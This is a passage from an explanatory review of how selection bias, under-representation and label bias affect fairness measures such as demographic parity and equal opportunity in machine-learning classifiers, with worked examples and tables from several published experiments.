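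The general theorem is that the correct model's average prediction falls below a group's true base rate if selection favoured its negative cases, and rises above it if selection favoured its positive cases. So if selection worked against one group's positive cases and either left the other group alone or favoured its positive cases, the correct model will show a demographic parity difference on the data, however large the dataset. (The paper measures this difference using average predicted probabilities rather than the share of people approved.)

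There is an exception when a group's features reveal nothing about its members' outcomes. The size of the gap depends on how well the features predict the outcome:

| Chances in the two halves of each group | Correct model's average on B's records | Gap from group A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 80% and 20% | 44% | 6 points |
| 95% and 5% | 36.5% | 13.5 points |
| 100% and 0% | 33% | 17 points |

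In every row, group B's base rate in the data is 33%. The last row matches Blum and Stangl's example, in which even a perfect classifier fails demographic parity on the biased data. Better features make the correct model look less fair by this measure.

An auditor could easily misread these results. In the 80% and 20% case, a model that learned the biased data would show a gap of 17 points. The correct model would reduce the gap to 6 points, and the auditor might ask the developer to remove the rest. If the developer did so by adding 6 points to every prediction for group B, the model would average 56% across all of group B and 50% across all of group A.

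Equal opportunity works better here because this kind of selection doesn't change a fixed model's true positive rate. If the correct model approves everyone with an 80% chance, its true positive rate for group B is 80% in both the population and the data. Blum and Stangl use this property to argue for equal opportunity over demographic parity when positive cases are missing from one group.

Favier and colleagues caution that bias affecting both groups equally does not guarantee a zero gap either. Suppose half of the positive cases are missing from both groups. Group A still consists of people with 80% and 20% chances, but everyone in group B has a 50% chance. The correct model averages 44% on group A's records and 50% on group B's, a 6-point gap, even though the groups have the same base rate and the same retention ratio. There would be no gap if the chances were distributed the same way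 in both groups.

These results also extend to more than two groups, taken in pairs, but they rely on the strong assumption that, among people with the same group and outcome, selection does not depend on the features. Favier and colleagues call this a simplification needed for the mathematics and accept that real data may not satisfy it. In the example, the 250 positive cases that group B lost came from each half in proportion to the number of positive cases there. If all 250 had come from the half with good prospects, the correct model would have averaged 40% on the remaining records. If as many as possible had come from the other half, it would have averaged 48%. Group B's base rate in the data would be 33% in both cases, so the auditor could not tell from the base rate alone how large a gap to expect.

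### Questions to ask before interpreting a gap

An analyst should ask how the members of each group got into the data before asking why the groups differ. If one group's records come from a routine screening programme and the other's from an emergency department, the two groups' retention ratios are unlikely to match. A single process can also treat groups differently, as when a loan officer applies a different standard to each.

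The next step is to work out, for each group separately, whether people with the positive outcome were more or less likely to be included than people with the negative outcome. Even if two groups have the same overall response rate, the former borrowers who hang up on a lender may mostly be defaulters in one group and mostly people who distrust the lender, whether or not they repaid, in the other.

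The analyst can then ask how different the retention ratios would have to be to account for the whole gap. Suppose the base rates in the data are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, an odds ratio of 2.25. Selection could explain the whole gap only if group A's retention ratio were 2.25 times group B's. If the analyst has good reason to think it was at most 1.5 times as large, they can conclude that the true odds ratio is at least 1.5. If the analyst also knows that group B's data are free of selection bias, then group A's true base rate is at least 50%, and at least 10 of the 20 percentage points are real.

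How much any remaining bias matters depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know whether one group has better odds than another may be able to use data in which both groups are distorted equally. A doctor who tells patients their risk of a disease cannot use such data, because each patient needs an accurate estimate of their own risk.

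## Does under-representing a group make a model unfair to it?

When a model works badly for a group, a common explanation is that the training data included too few of its members. *Gender Shades* reported that commercial face-analysis software made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. As Rolf, Worledge and colleagues recount in *Representation Matters* (2021), companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their models served badly, which often made the models more accurate overall as well.

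Comparisons of finished models often fit this explanation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested one model on three collections of chest X-rays. In all three, it did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were scarcer in the data. But the model may have done worse on older patients because their X-rays are harder to read. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change a group's share of the training data and then test every model on the same people.

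### Why scarcity could matter

Scarcity can hurt a group because the model has too few examples to learn whatever is specific to that group. Rolf and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which two groups share the same effect of each feature but start from a different baseline. The expected squared error for group g is

σ² × (1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n)

where σ² is the unavoidable noise, n_g the number of people from the group, n the total number of people and d the number of features. Everyone's data help to estimate the shared effects, but only the group's own data help to estimate its baseline. With 20 members in the data, the term 1/n_g adds 5% to the unavoidable error. With 2,000, it adds 0.05%.

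Under-representation can also hurt a group when a model applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose 30% of group A's renters repay their loans and 70% of group B's do, and the lender's model uses data on whether applicants rent but not on which group they belong to. If group A supplies 95% of the renters in the data, the model estimates a repayment rate of 32% for all renters. A lender that requires at least 50% will reject them all, including group B's, most of whom would repay. If group B supplied 60% of the renters instead, the estimate would be 54% and the lender would approve them all, including group A's, most of whom would default.

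The first problem, unlike the second, shrinks as the lender gathers more records from group B, even if the group's share stays at 5%. Giving the model each applicant's group would let it learn 30% and 70%, but it would then have to learn more from group B's few records. Rolf and colleagues found that performance for scarce groups could fall more steeply when the model used group membership as a feature. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) makes the general point that a model too inflexible to capture one group's pattern can serve that group badly even with unlimited clean data.

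Neither problem arises if both groups follow the same pattern and group A includes the kinds of people found in group B. A model trained only on group A would then work for both groups.

### Removing a group at random

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested the common explanation that under-representing a group makes a model unfair to it. They used seven datasets, which gave eight pairings of a dataset with a protected characteristic. For each pairing, they randomly removed 0, 20, 80 or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept the group in the test data. They repeated the training ten times at each level, and no model received the protected characteristic as an input.

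In a second experiment they kept everyone in the data but changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. These are the equal opportunity differences in percentage points, for logistic regression on the first six rows and neural networks on the two sets of medical images:

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Nobody removed | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
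|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income data, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult income data, unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Florida criminal records, African-Americans | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime in US communities, non-white | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| US employment survey, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German loans, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
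| NIH chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, people with very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of a group never changed the gap by more than 3 points. Even removing the whole group widened it significantly only for women in the Adult data and the X-rays.

The result for women in the Adult data may have a simple cause. The dataset records whether a married person is a husband or a wife. A model trained only on men can learn that husbands tend to earn more, but it has no examples of wives to learn from.

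Removing all unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap for them. In another version of the experiment, which used a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), it raised their true positive rate from 35% to 51%. Only 7% of unmarried people in the data earned more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained only on married people predicts high incomes more often. It identifies more of the unmarried high earners, but presumably also labels more low earners as high earners, an error that equal opportunity does not count.

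Some of the stable results are weak evidence. The German dataset has only 1,000 borrowers, so a test set of 10% contains about 11 young people with good credit. The gap varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change of several points. The results also depend on the choice of measure. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases. By this measure, the model for skin conditions was 1 point better for people with very dark skin when nobody was missing, but 3 points worse after the researchers removed 20% of them.

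Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation in training data, but they warn against using their result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly to test models, because a developer can't measure how a model treats people who are missing from the test data.

The experiment tests the effect of having too few members of a group in the data, not the effect of having unrepresentative ones. The researchers removed people at random within each group, so the retention ratio was 1 at every level except complete removal.

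### Wrong labels did more damage

In the Adult data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels to negative widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the data. Changing all of them reduced the model's true positive rate for women from 53% to 5%. In the X-ray data, the same change reduced the rate from 44% to 3%.

The gap worsened most where the other features revealed who belonged to the group, which lets a model learn a separate, wrong pattern for that group. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the features revealed group membership by training a second model to predict it. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was above 0.9 for women in the Adult data and the X-rays, but only 0.69 for race in the Florida records.

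A model that can't distinguish the group from others applies the wrong pattern to everyone. In the Florida records, flipping every positive label cut the model's true positive rate from 68% to 7% for African-American defendants and from 85% to 22% for white ones. The gap between the two rates narrowed from 17 points to 15, so the gap alone would suggest an improvement. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) also found, in mammograms, that the effect of mislabelling one group depended on the group's size and on how easily a model could distinguish it.

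Ceccon and colleagues also tested leaving out the disadvantaged group after flipping a fifth of the positive labels. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight cases. They conclude that omitting a group can be better than including it with biased labels, but the evidence is thin. In five of those six cases, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The sixth case was unmarried people, for whom removal had narrowed the gap even with correct labels.

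### Sex balance in chest X-rays

An influential earlier experiment reached a more worrying conclusion. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases from the same NIH collection of X-rays. They made women 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training data while keeping its size fixed at 48,568 images. They used the same number of images of each disease for men and women, so that differences in how common the diseases were in each group could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

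Models trained only on men had a lower AUC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training data, the average result for that sex was significantly worse than with a balanced set. Balancing the data did not detectably worsen results for the other sex. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well for men as one trained only on men. The same pattern appeared with two other network architectures and in a second dataset, CheXpert.

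On the X-rays, Larrazabal and colleagues found, as Ceccon and colleagues did, that a model trained without women performed worse on women. Their emphasis differed, since Larrazabal and colleagues looked for any reliable loss of accuracy, while Ceccon and colleagues compared a change of 5 points with the much larger effect of wrong labels. Larrazabal and colleagues also replaced women with men to keep the total constant, whereas Ceccon and colleagues removed women without replacing them.

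Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, later varied the proportion of each sex in the same two collections and found that imbalance was not the only cause of the gap. Which sex the models performed better on also depended strongly on the collection. If the cause were anatomical, such as breast tissue obscuring the lungs, women should be at a disadvantage in both. Weng and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to factors specific to each dataset. Balancing the data was still often the best available remedy, but it did not close every gap.

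### How different the groups are

Rolf and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such results. They varied the shares of two groups in five datasets and described each group's loss with the formula

loss for group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

The first term depends on the number of people from the group, the second on the total number of people, and δ is the loss that more data cannot remove. σ and τ measure how much each kind of data matters, and p and q how quickly the loss falls as the data grow. If the first term dominates, only more data from the group will reduce the loss, whereas data from anyone will reduce it if the second term dominates.

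One task was to classify pictures by whether they showed something that travels by air or by land. The groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The second term was almost zero, so pictures of planes did little to help the model recognise birds. The estimate of p for animals was 0.47, so cutting the animal pictures to a tenth would roughly triple the part of the loss that depends on them (10^0.47 is about 3). For women in the Adult data, p was 0.018, so the same cut would raise that part by only about 4%. Rolf and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact values, because quite different values can fit the same data.

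This agrees with the other experiment on Adult, in which Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women and found almost no change. The model could apparently learn most of what it needed to make predictions about women from men's records.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula and colleagues looked for something a developer could measure in advance. They partly trained neural networks on random samples from four datasets, then finished the training on sets of fixed size in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The share made no difference to accuracy for some groups, but for others a straight line fitted to the results rose by up to 14 percentage points between 0 and 100%. A model for X-rays was equally accurate for old people whether or not this last stage of training included any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on pictures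 from one source when it had not trained on that source.

The effect of extra data on a group did not depend consistently on how scarce the group had been in the earlier training data, how poorly the model had performed on it, or how unevenly its cases were split between positive and negative. X-rays of patients with support devices, for example, made up less than a fifth of the earlier data, yet adding more did not help.

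The distance between the groups' representations was a better predictor. A representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from each input before it makes a prediction. Alloula and colleagues compared the representations of people who had the same outcome but belonged to different groups. The further apart the groups' representations were, the more a group's results depended on its share of the data.

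The simplest example used red and green handwritten digits, which the model had to sort into even and odd. Colour has nothing to do with the answer, and the model did well on red digits even when this stage of training included only green ones. When the groups were instead digits above and below 5, accuracy on a group fell sharply as its share of the training data shrank, because seeing examples of 7 doesn't teach a model that 3 is odd.

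They also prove a limit for models that share a representation and differ only in the final step:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Here ε is the total variation distance between the groups' representations, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap. The formula holds if accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight. In practice the limit is loose. In the digits experiment, ε was 0.17 for high and low digits, which allows a change of 34 points. It was about half that for red and green, which allows 17 points, but the real change was close to zero. The correlation between distance and sensitivity is therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

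In two large radiology models, representations differed more between image types than between ages, ethnic groups or sexes. As expected from this, balancing the data by the direction of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

Most of these experiments retrained only the last layer of the network. When the researchers trained whole networks, the effects could be up to ten times as large. This may help explain why Larrazabal and colleagues, who also trained whole networks, found clear differences between the sexes. The groupings were also coarse, and a model that is insensitive to the proportion of white people in its data may still be sensitive to the proportion of people from a particular ethnic minority.

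Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, controlled the difference between groups directly. They generated artificial brain scans and trained a model to outline one small structure, which they had deformed in group 1 but not in group 2. The score runs from 0 for no overlap with the true outline to 1 for a perfect match. Each training set had 126 scans:

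| Training data | Strong deformation, group 1 | Strong deformation, group 2 | Weak deformation, group 1 | Weak deformation, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half from each group | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Group 1 only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Group 2 only | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Leaving out group 1 lowered the model's score on that group by 13 points when its anatomy was very different, but by only 4 when the difference was small. Leaving out group 2 did less harm, perhaps because some scans in group 1 were only slightly deformed.

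With the strong deformation, training on group 1 alone produced a smaller gap than training on the balanced set. It reduced the gap from 5 points to 1 by raising group 1's score one point and lowering group 2's by five. A developer who looked only at the gap would prefer this model despite the harm to group 2. With only 15 test scans per group, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

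### How much data is left

The number of people who remain can matter more than the share removed. Even after Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women from the Adult and NIH training sets, each set still had more than 2,000 women, which may be enough for a simple model. The gap for women in the Adult data jumped only when no women were left.

Rolf and colleagues found thresholds of this kind in image classification. In the air-or-land task, the overall loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of the 10,000 training images, or fewer than 1,000. In a task to recognise malignant skin lesions, it rose when images of patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of about 4,100 training images, or fewer than roughly 800. Between the extremes of a group's share, the overall loss changed little even though the losses for each group could change considerably, so an average over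 everyone can hide the effect of that share.

A representative sample isn't always the best one either. Rolf and colleagues show that if the formula holds with the same σ and p for every group, minimizing loss across the whole population means giving small groups more than their share of the training data. With p = 1, each group's ideal share is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. If there are two groups and one makes up 10% of the population, it should make up 25% of the training data, because √0.1 is a third of √0.9. A model learns more from a group's tenth example than from its thousandth, so extra records from a small group can be worth more even to a developer who cares only about average accuracy.

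### When size is the only difference

Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, tested the effect of group size alone. They used more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They randomly assigned applicants an invented protected characteristic to create two groups split 50/50, 90/10 or 99/1, and repeated the assignment ten times for each split.

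On average, the models treated the groups equally, however small the minority was. This result was almost guaranteed, because a coin toss is unrelated to an applicant's characteristics or to fraud. The experiment confirms that small size alone does not create a systematic disadvantage, but few real groups differ from the majority only in size.

When one group was very small, results varied widely between individual datasets, and a model could look unfair to either group by chance. Some of this variation probably arose because the test data contained so few fraudsters from the small group. The test data covered the last two of eight months. If applications arrived at a steady rate, a group making up 1% of applicants had about 1,250 people in the test data, of whom only a dozen or so were fraudsters. If the model missed two more of them, the group's rate of missed fraud would rise by around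 16 percentage points.

The models became unfair on average when Pombal and colleagues gave the groups real differences. When one group had two or four times the other's fraud rate, the model wrongly blocked more of that group's honest applicants and missed fewer of its fraudsters. Hiding group membership from the model was enough to balance the error rates. In another version, the groups had the same size and fraud rate, but two added features distinguished fraud from honest applications much better in one group. The model then made more errors of both kinds in the other group. Hiding group membership widened the gap in false positives, and equalising the fraud rates could not help because they were already equal.

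### When removal depends on the outcome

Experiments that remove positive and negative cases at different rates change a group's retention ratio as well as its size. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* trained medical-imaging models to detect a disease on data where it was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. When only men have the disease in the data, the retention ratio for women is zero, which is an extreme case. A model can then use signs of a person's sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the paper attributes the resulting sex bias to this shortcut. The test pool had only 40 cases, so estimates of the effect's size are rough.

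In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick and colleagues tested whether methods designed to make models fair still work on biased data. They added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias to a dataset and measured accuracy on both the distorted data and the fair data. According to Favier and colleagues, they concluded that the supposed conflict between accuracy and fairness is false. They also acknowledged that all their fairness-aware models "succumb to selection bias" except one. That model was semi-supervised, meaning that it also learned from people whose outcomes nobody had recorded, and its performance stayed constant as the bias increased.

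Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, ran a larger comparison on four public datasets and an artificial one. They varied the share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases they kept from 10% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points, and separately did the same for its negative cases. This gave 100 versions of each training set, with the ratio between the two rates ranging from 0.1 to 10. In ten versions the rates were equal, so the group shrank but its balance of positive and negative cases stayed the same. They left the test data unchanged.

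Many of the fairness methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Some were worse on both counts than an ordinary logistic regression trained on the original data. Logistic regression stayed fairly stable and was often fairer than methods designed for fairness. This stability is consistent with the odds formula, because the gap may hardly change when a model can't learn a separate pattern for each group.

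Three methods remained stable in both accuracy and fairness. Two of them change the weight of records in training, and the third, exponentiated gradient, adds a fairness requirement to the training. The simplest, reweighing, gives each combination of group and outcome a weight that makes the groups' base rates equal. This undoes much of the removal's effect on the base rate, but it would also erase a real difference between the groups.

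Adjusting a finished model's decisions for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, also kept the gap in error rates stable on every dataset except the German loans. This is better than Kallus and Zhou's examples of residual unfairness would suggest, probably because Sharma and colleagues removed people at random within each outcome, so thresholds chosen on the distorted data still work on the test data. In Kallus and Zhou's loan example, selection also depended on credit scores.

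Selection that also depends on features can harm a model more, even if it removes no more people. In an experiment by Tepeli and Gonçalves, models trained on clustered samples were generally worse than those trained on random samples, although both kinds of sample usually had 30 examples for each outcome.

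## Can selection bias be detected and corrected?

Du and Wu point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can reconstruct the target population from the selected sample. Suppose a lender has a file of 600 repaid loans and 400 defaults. The file could be a complete record of 1,000 loans, or it could be what remains of 1,600 loans after half of the 1,200 repaid ones went missing. The rows are the same in both cases, so the lender cannot tell from the file alone which is true.

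Gaps in a dataset may be signs of selection. If no borrower has a credit score below 600, for example, a rule probably excluded people with lower scores. Some causal discovery methods, which use correlations to infer which variables may influence others, also allow for the possibility that selection shaped the data. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) describes an algorithm called FCI as the foundation of this work. FCI can narrow the possible explanations to a set that fit the data equally well, but it cannot recover the outcomes of people missing from the dataset.

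### Outside information

An investigator can compare a dataset with a census, but published figures often include only the margins, the totals for one characteristic at a time. Suppose half of a town's adults are women, half are over 50, and each combination of sex and age makes up a quarter of the population. A dataset is 40% younger women, 10% older women, 10% younger men and 40% older men. Both margins match the census, but the dataset has less than half the older women it should. To notice this, the investigator needs population figures for sex and age combined. Liu and colleagues, writing about medical prediction models, note that census records and national registries often provide combined figures for only a few basic characteristics. For other variables, the investigator may find only averages and measures of spread.

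Some registers record the outcome itself, as the US government's count of vaccinations did. An investigator can then divide the odds of the outcome in the dataset by the odds in the register to get the retention ratio. Without such a register, the investigator can follow up people who did not take part. Suppose a health survey invites 10,000 people and 4,000 respond, of whom 10% have diabetes. The survey team picks 200 of the 6,000 non-respondents at random and visits them at home. This time 180 agree to answer, and 36 of them (20%) have diabetes. The estimated rate among everyone invited is

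0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

On these figures, about 25% of people with diabetes answered the original survey, compared with 43% of people without it, so the retention ratio was about 0.58. The overall rate could be from 14.8% to 20.8%, depending on how many of the 20 people who refused twice have diabetes, before allowing for sampling error.

A record of each inclusion step helps locate the cause of selection bias. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The lender's log shows that 900 applications from group A and 890 from group B reached the analyst, who kept 850 from group A and 450 from group B. The investigator should look first at the analyst's cleaning rules. Such a log takes little effort to keep but is hard to reconstruct later, especially if the analyst has deleted the original files.

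### Reweighting step by step

Reweighting gives each record a weight inversely proportional to its probability of being selected. Suppose a lender has application forms from all 10,000 applicants but knows the outcomes of only 2,600. Whether it knows an applicant's outcome depends only on whether the applicant had a degree.

| Kind of applicant | All applicants | Outcome known | Selection probability | Weight |
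|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, degree | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Group A, no degree | 2,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Group B, degree | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Group B, no degree | 4,000 | 400 | 0.1 | 10 |

For each kind of applicant, the lender counts the forms and the records with outcomes. Dividing the number of records by the number of forms gives the selection probability, and the weight is the inverse of this probability. The 200 records of people in group A without degrees therefore count as 2,000.

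In training, the lender multiplies the loss on each record by its weight, so a mistake about someone without a degree adds five times as much to the total loss as the same mistake about a graduate. The lender should use the same weights to measure fairness. Suppose the model approves 80% of graduates and 30% of other applicants in both groups. In the unweighted records, it approves 74% of group A and 58% of group B, a gap of 16 percentage points. With the weights, the rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points, which is what it would be among all 10,000 applicants.

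Reweighting makes estimates less precise, because a few records count for many people. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 2,600 records here, it is about 1,470. The design effect, which is the number of records divided by the effective sample size, is about 1.8.

If the lender has only margins for the target population, it can use raking. This method adjusts the weights to match one margin, then the next, and repeats until they all match. Raking would not help with the town's missing older women, because both margins were already correct.

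As with the UK Biobank weights, the result is reliable only if the analyst has recorded everything that affected both selection and the outcome. Everyone must also have had some chance of selection, and very small chances make the result unstable.

When there are too many combinations of features to count, analysts can use density ratio estimation, which estimates how common each combination is in the target population relative to the data. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) applied this technique to biased transaction data on people in Japan who had changed jobs, to estimate the share who got a pay rise. According to the paper, the technique's usual assumption is equivalent to data being missing at random. The paper also made a further correction to the outcomes.

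### Reweighting the fairness constraint

Du and Wu's method was an early attempt to train fair models on selected data. It minimises the weighted loss while keeping the weighted demographic parity difference small. Because the selection probabilities are only estimates, the method repeats two steps to allow for errors in them. It finds the probabilities, within a margin around the estimates, that maximise the current model's loss, then adjusts the model to reduce its loss under those probabilities.

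One version of the method estimates the selection probabilities from the features of people in the target population, as the lender did. A second version works without data on the target population but needs stronger assumptions. It sorts the training data into clusters of similar people and assumes that everyone in a cluster had the same selection probability, and that the probabilities were not too far from uniform.

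Du and Wu tested both versions on the Adult income data and on Dutch census data, with sex as the protected characteristic. For Adult, they kept 70% of people with at least ten years of education and 30% of the others. For the Dutch data, they kept 75% of married people and 25% of unmarried people. The table shows averages over 20 runs. "Gap" is the demographic parity difference in percentage points, and accuracy is measured on the test data, to which they did not apply this selection.

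| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap, training | Adult gap, test | Dutch accuracy | Dutch gap, training | Dutch gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, representative data | 81% | 15.6 | 13.7 | 77% | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary model | 79% | 13.4 | 12.3 | 68% | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Unweighted fairness constraint | 76% | 2.3 | 9.6 | 66% | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| Weighted loss, unweighted constraint | 79% | 3.5 | 10.5 | 69% | 3.2 | 8.1 |
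| Weighted loss and constraint | 78% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 69% | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| The same, without data on the target population | 77% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 68% | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The unweighted constraint kept the gap below 3 points in the training data, but the gap was almost 10 points in the test data. Weighting only the loss did not solve this. The test gap fell below 5 points, which Du and Wu counted as fair, only when they also weighted the constraint.

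The version without data on the target population had the smallest gaps, but this does not show that it found the true selection probabilities. It was slightly less accurate, so it may have reduced the gaps by giving up more accuracy. The experiment also suited the method, because selection depended on features that appear in both datasets. Du and Wu left outcome-dependent selection for future work.

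### When one group loses positive cases

Blum and Stangl found a remedy for one kind of selection on the outcome, in which a random subset of positive cases is missing from only one group. They train a model to make as few mistakes as possible on the biased data, but require it to have the same true positive rate in both groups. They prove that, under certain conditions, this equal opportunity constraint leads to the model that is most accurate in the true population.

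The proof assumes that the best rule for each group approves the same share of people and makes random errors at the same rate, so the groups have equal base rates. It also assumes unlimited data and a model that can apply a different rule to each group.

In the earlier example, the best rule was wrong about a third of people, and only a third of group B's positive cases remained. If group A is three times the size of group B, the rule approves 27 people in group A for every nine in group B:

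| People the best rule approves | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 9 |
| Group B, before selection | 6 | 3 |
| Group B, in the data | 2 | 3 |

Without a constraint, the model would reject the five people left in group B, because that means two mistakes instead of three. With the constraint, it can reject everyone in group B only if it also rejects all 27 people in group A, which would mean 18 mistakes there instead of nine. That would avoid one mistake in group B but add nine in group A, so the model uses the best rule instead.

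This comparison leads to Blum and Stangl's condition:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the share of people the best rule gets wrong, and β is the share of group B's positive cases that stay in the data. The first term is the error added by rejecting everyone in group A whom the best rule would approve. The second is the same for group B, and it is negative if most of those people left in the data are negative cases. The condition always holds if group B is less than half of the population and the best rule is wrong about less than a third of people.

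It can fail when outcomes are hard to predict. If group B is 40% of the population, the best rule misclassifies 45% of people, and only a tenth of group B's positive cases remain, the left-hand side is about −0.1. The constrained model then rejects everyone in both groups.

This kind of selection leaves a fixed rule's true positive rate unchanged, so the best rule also satisfies the constraint on the biased data, and training does not rule it out.

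Group A can also serve as the reference for reweighting. Suppose half of group A and a third of group B have the positive outcome in the data, so the odds of that outcome are 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If the true base rates are equal, β must be 0.5, and the developer can count each of group B's positive cases twice.

Blum and Stangl also show how label bias can hide selection bias from this comparison. Suppose group B has 300 positive and 900 negative cases, but two-thirds of the negative cases are missing from the data and half of the positive cases are labeled negative. The data then contain 150 cases labeled positive and 450 labeled negative, which is still 25% positive. If group A's base rate is also 25%, reweighting will change nothing, even though half of group B's positive cases have the wrong label. The equal opportunity constraint can still work here if a more general version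 of the condition holds.

### When the reference group is distorted too

If group A has also lost two-thirds of its positive cases, its 27 people are reduced to six positive and nine negative cases. Rejecting these 15 people makes three fewer mistakes than accepting them, and rejecting group B's people avoids one more. A model that rejects everyone therefore makes fewer mistakes on the data than the best rule, and it also satisfies the constraint.

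Reweighting group B to match group A also fails if group A's data is missing positive cases. If both groups have lost the same share of positive cases, their base rates in the data match and the developer sees nothing to correct. If half of group A's positive cases and a quarter of group B's remain, the developer will estimate β as 0.5 and double the weight of group B's positive cases. The groups will then match, but both will still appear to have half as many positive cases as they should.

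The developer needs another reference, such as a small unbiased sample. Diana and Tolbert show how to use one to estimate how many positive cases each group has lost, and then reweight the larger dataset. Suppose group B's base rate is 25% in the main dataset but 40% in an unbiased sample of 400 of its members. The odds of a positive case are 0.33 in the first and 0.67 in the second. Dividing them gives a retention ratio of about 0.5, so each positive case should count twice. With a sample of this size, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.61, which gives a weight between 1.6 and 2.4. Even this rough correction is much better than none, and it doesn't require the groups to have equal base rates.

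### How far the result extends

Sharma and Deshpande (2024) extended Blum and Stangl's theorem in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* They prove that the theorem's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They also allow the best rule's error rate to vary from person to person, as long as it is below one half for everyone and the groups still have equal base rates.

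The theorem extends to other populations if the model may decline to decide about people whose outcomes are hard to predict. The constraint can then recover the best decisions about everyone else. But if the model declines whenever someone's chance of the positive outcome is between 20% and 80%, the theorem does not cover the hardest cases.

Their most general result applies to any population with equal base rates and any family of models, provided that the best model stays the same under small changes to the data and group B's retention ratio is close to 1. If the best model stays the same under changes of up to 5%, the ratio must be between 0.95 and 1.05. Group B can lose most of its members, but it must lose positive and negative cases at almost the same rate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the severe loss of positive cases that made the original result striking.

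Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how much data the original result needs. They generated artificial populations in which 20% of people belonged to group B and even the best rule was wrong about 40% of people. They removed some of group B's positive cases, trained a simple model with seven parameters under an equalized odds constraint, and repeated this 50 times. They then measured how often the model made the same decision as the best rule:

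| Training examples | Average agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 300 examples and 90% of group B's positive cases missing, agreement was only about 64% in group B. With 3,000 examples, the constraint made the model worse when 20% or fewer of the positive cases were missing. With 30,000 examples, the constraint helped at almost every level of bias. The test was demanding, since few useful models are wrong 40% of the time, but many real models have far more than seven parameters.

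Unequal base rates did more damage. In one test, the best rule would have approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and 40% of group B's positive cases were missing. Even with 30,000 training examples, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on only 42% of group B. The actual base rates were closer, at 56% and 50%, because outcomes were noisy, but the best rule's true positive rates were 86% and 60%, so a strict constraint ruled it out.

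The constraint also did not help when the researchers removed members of group B at random. After they removed 99% of the group, agreement in group B was 69%. The group's retention ratio was still 1, but the model had too few examples to learn from.

### Worst-case bounds

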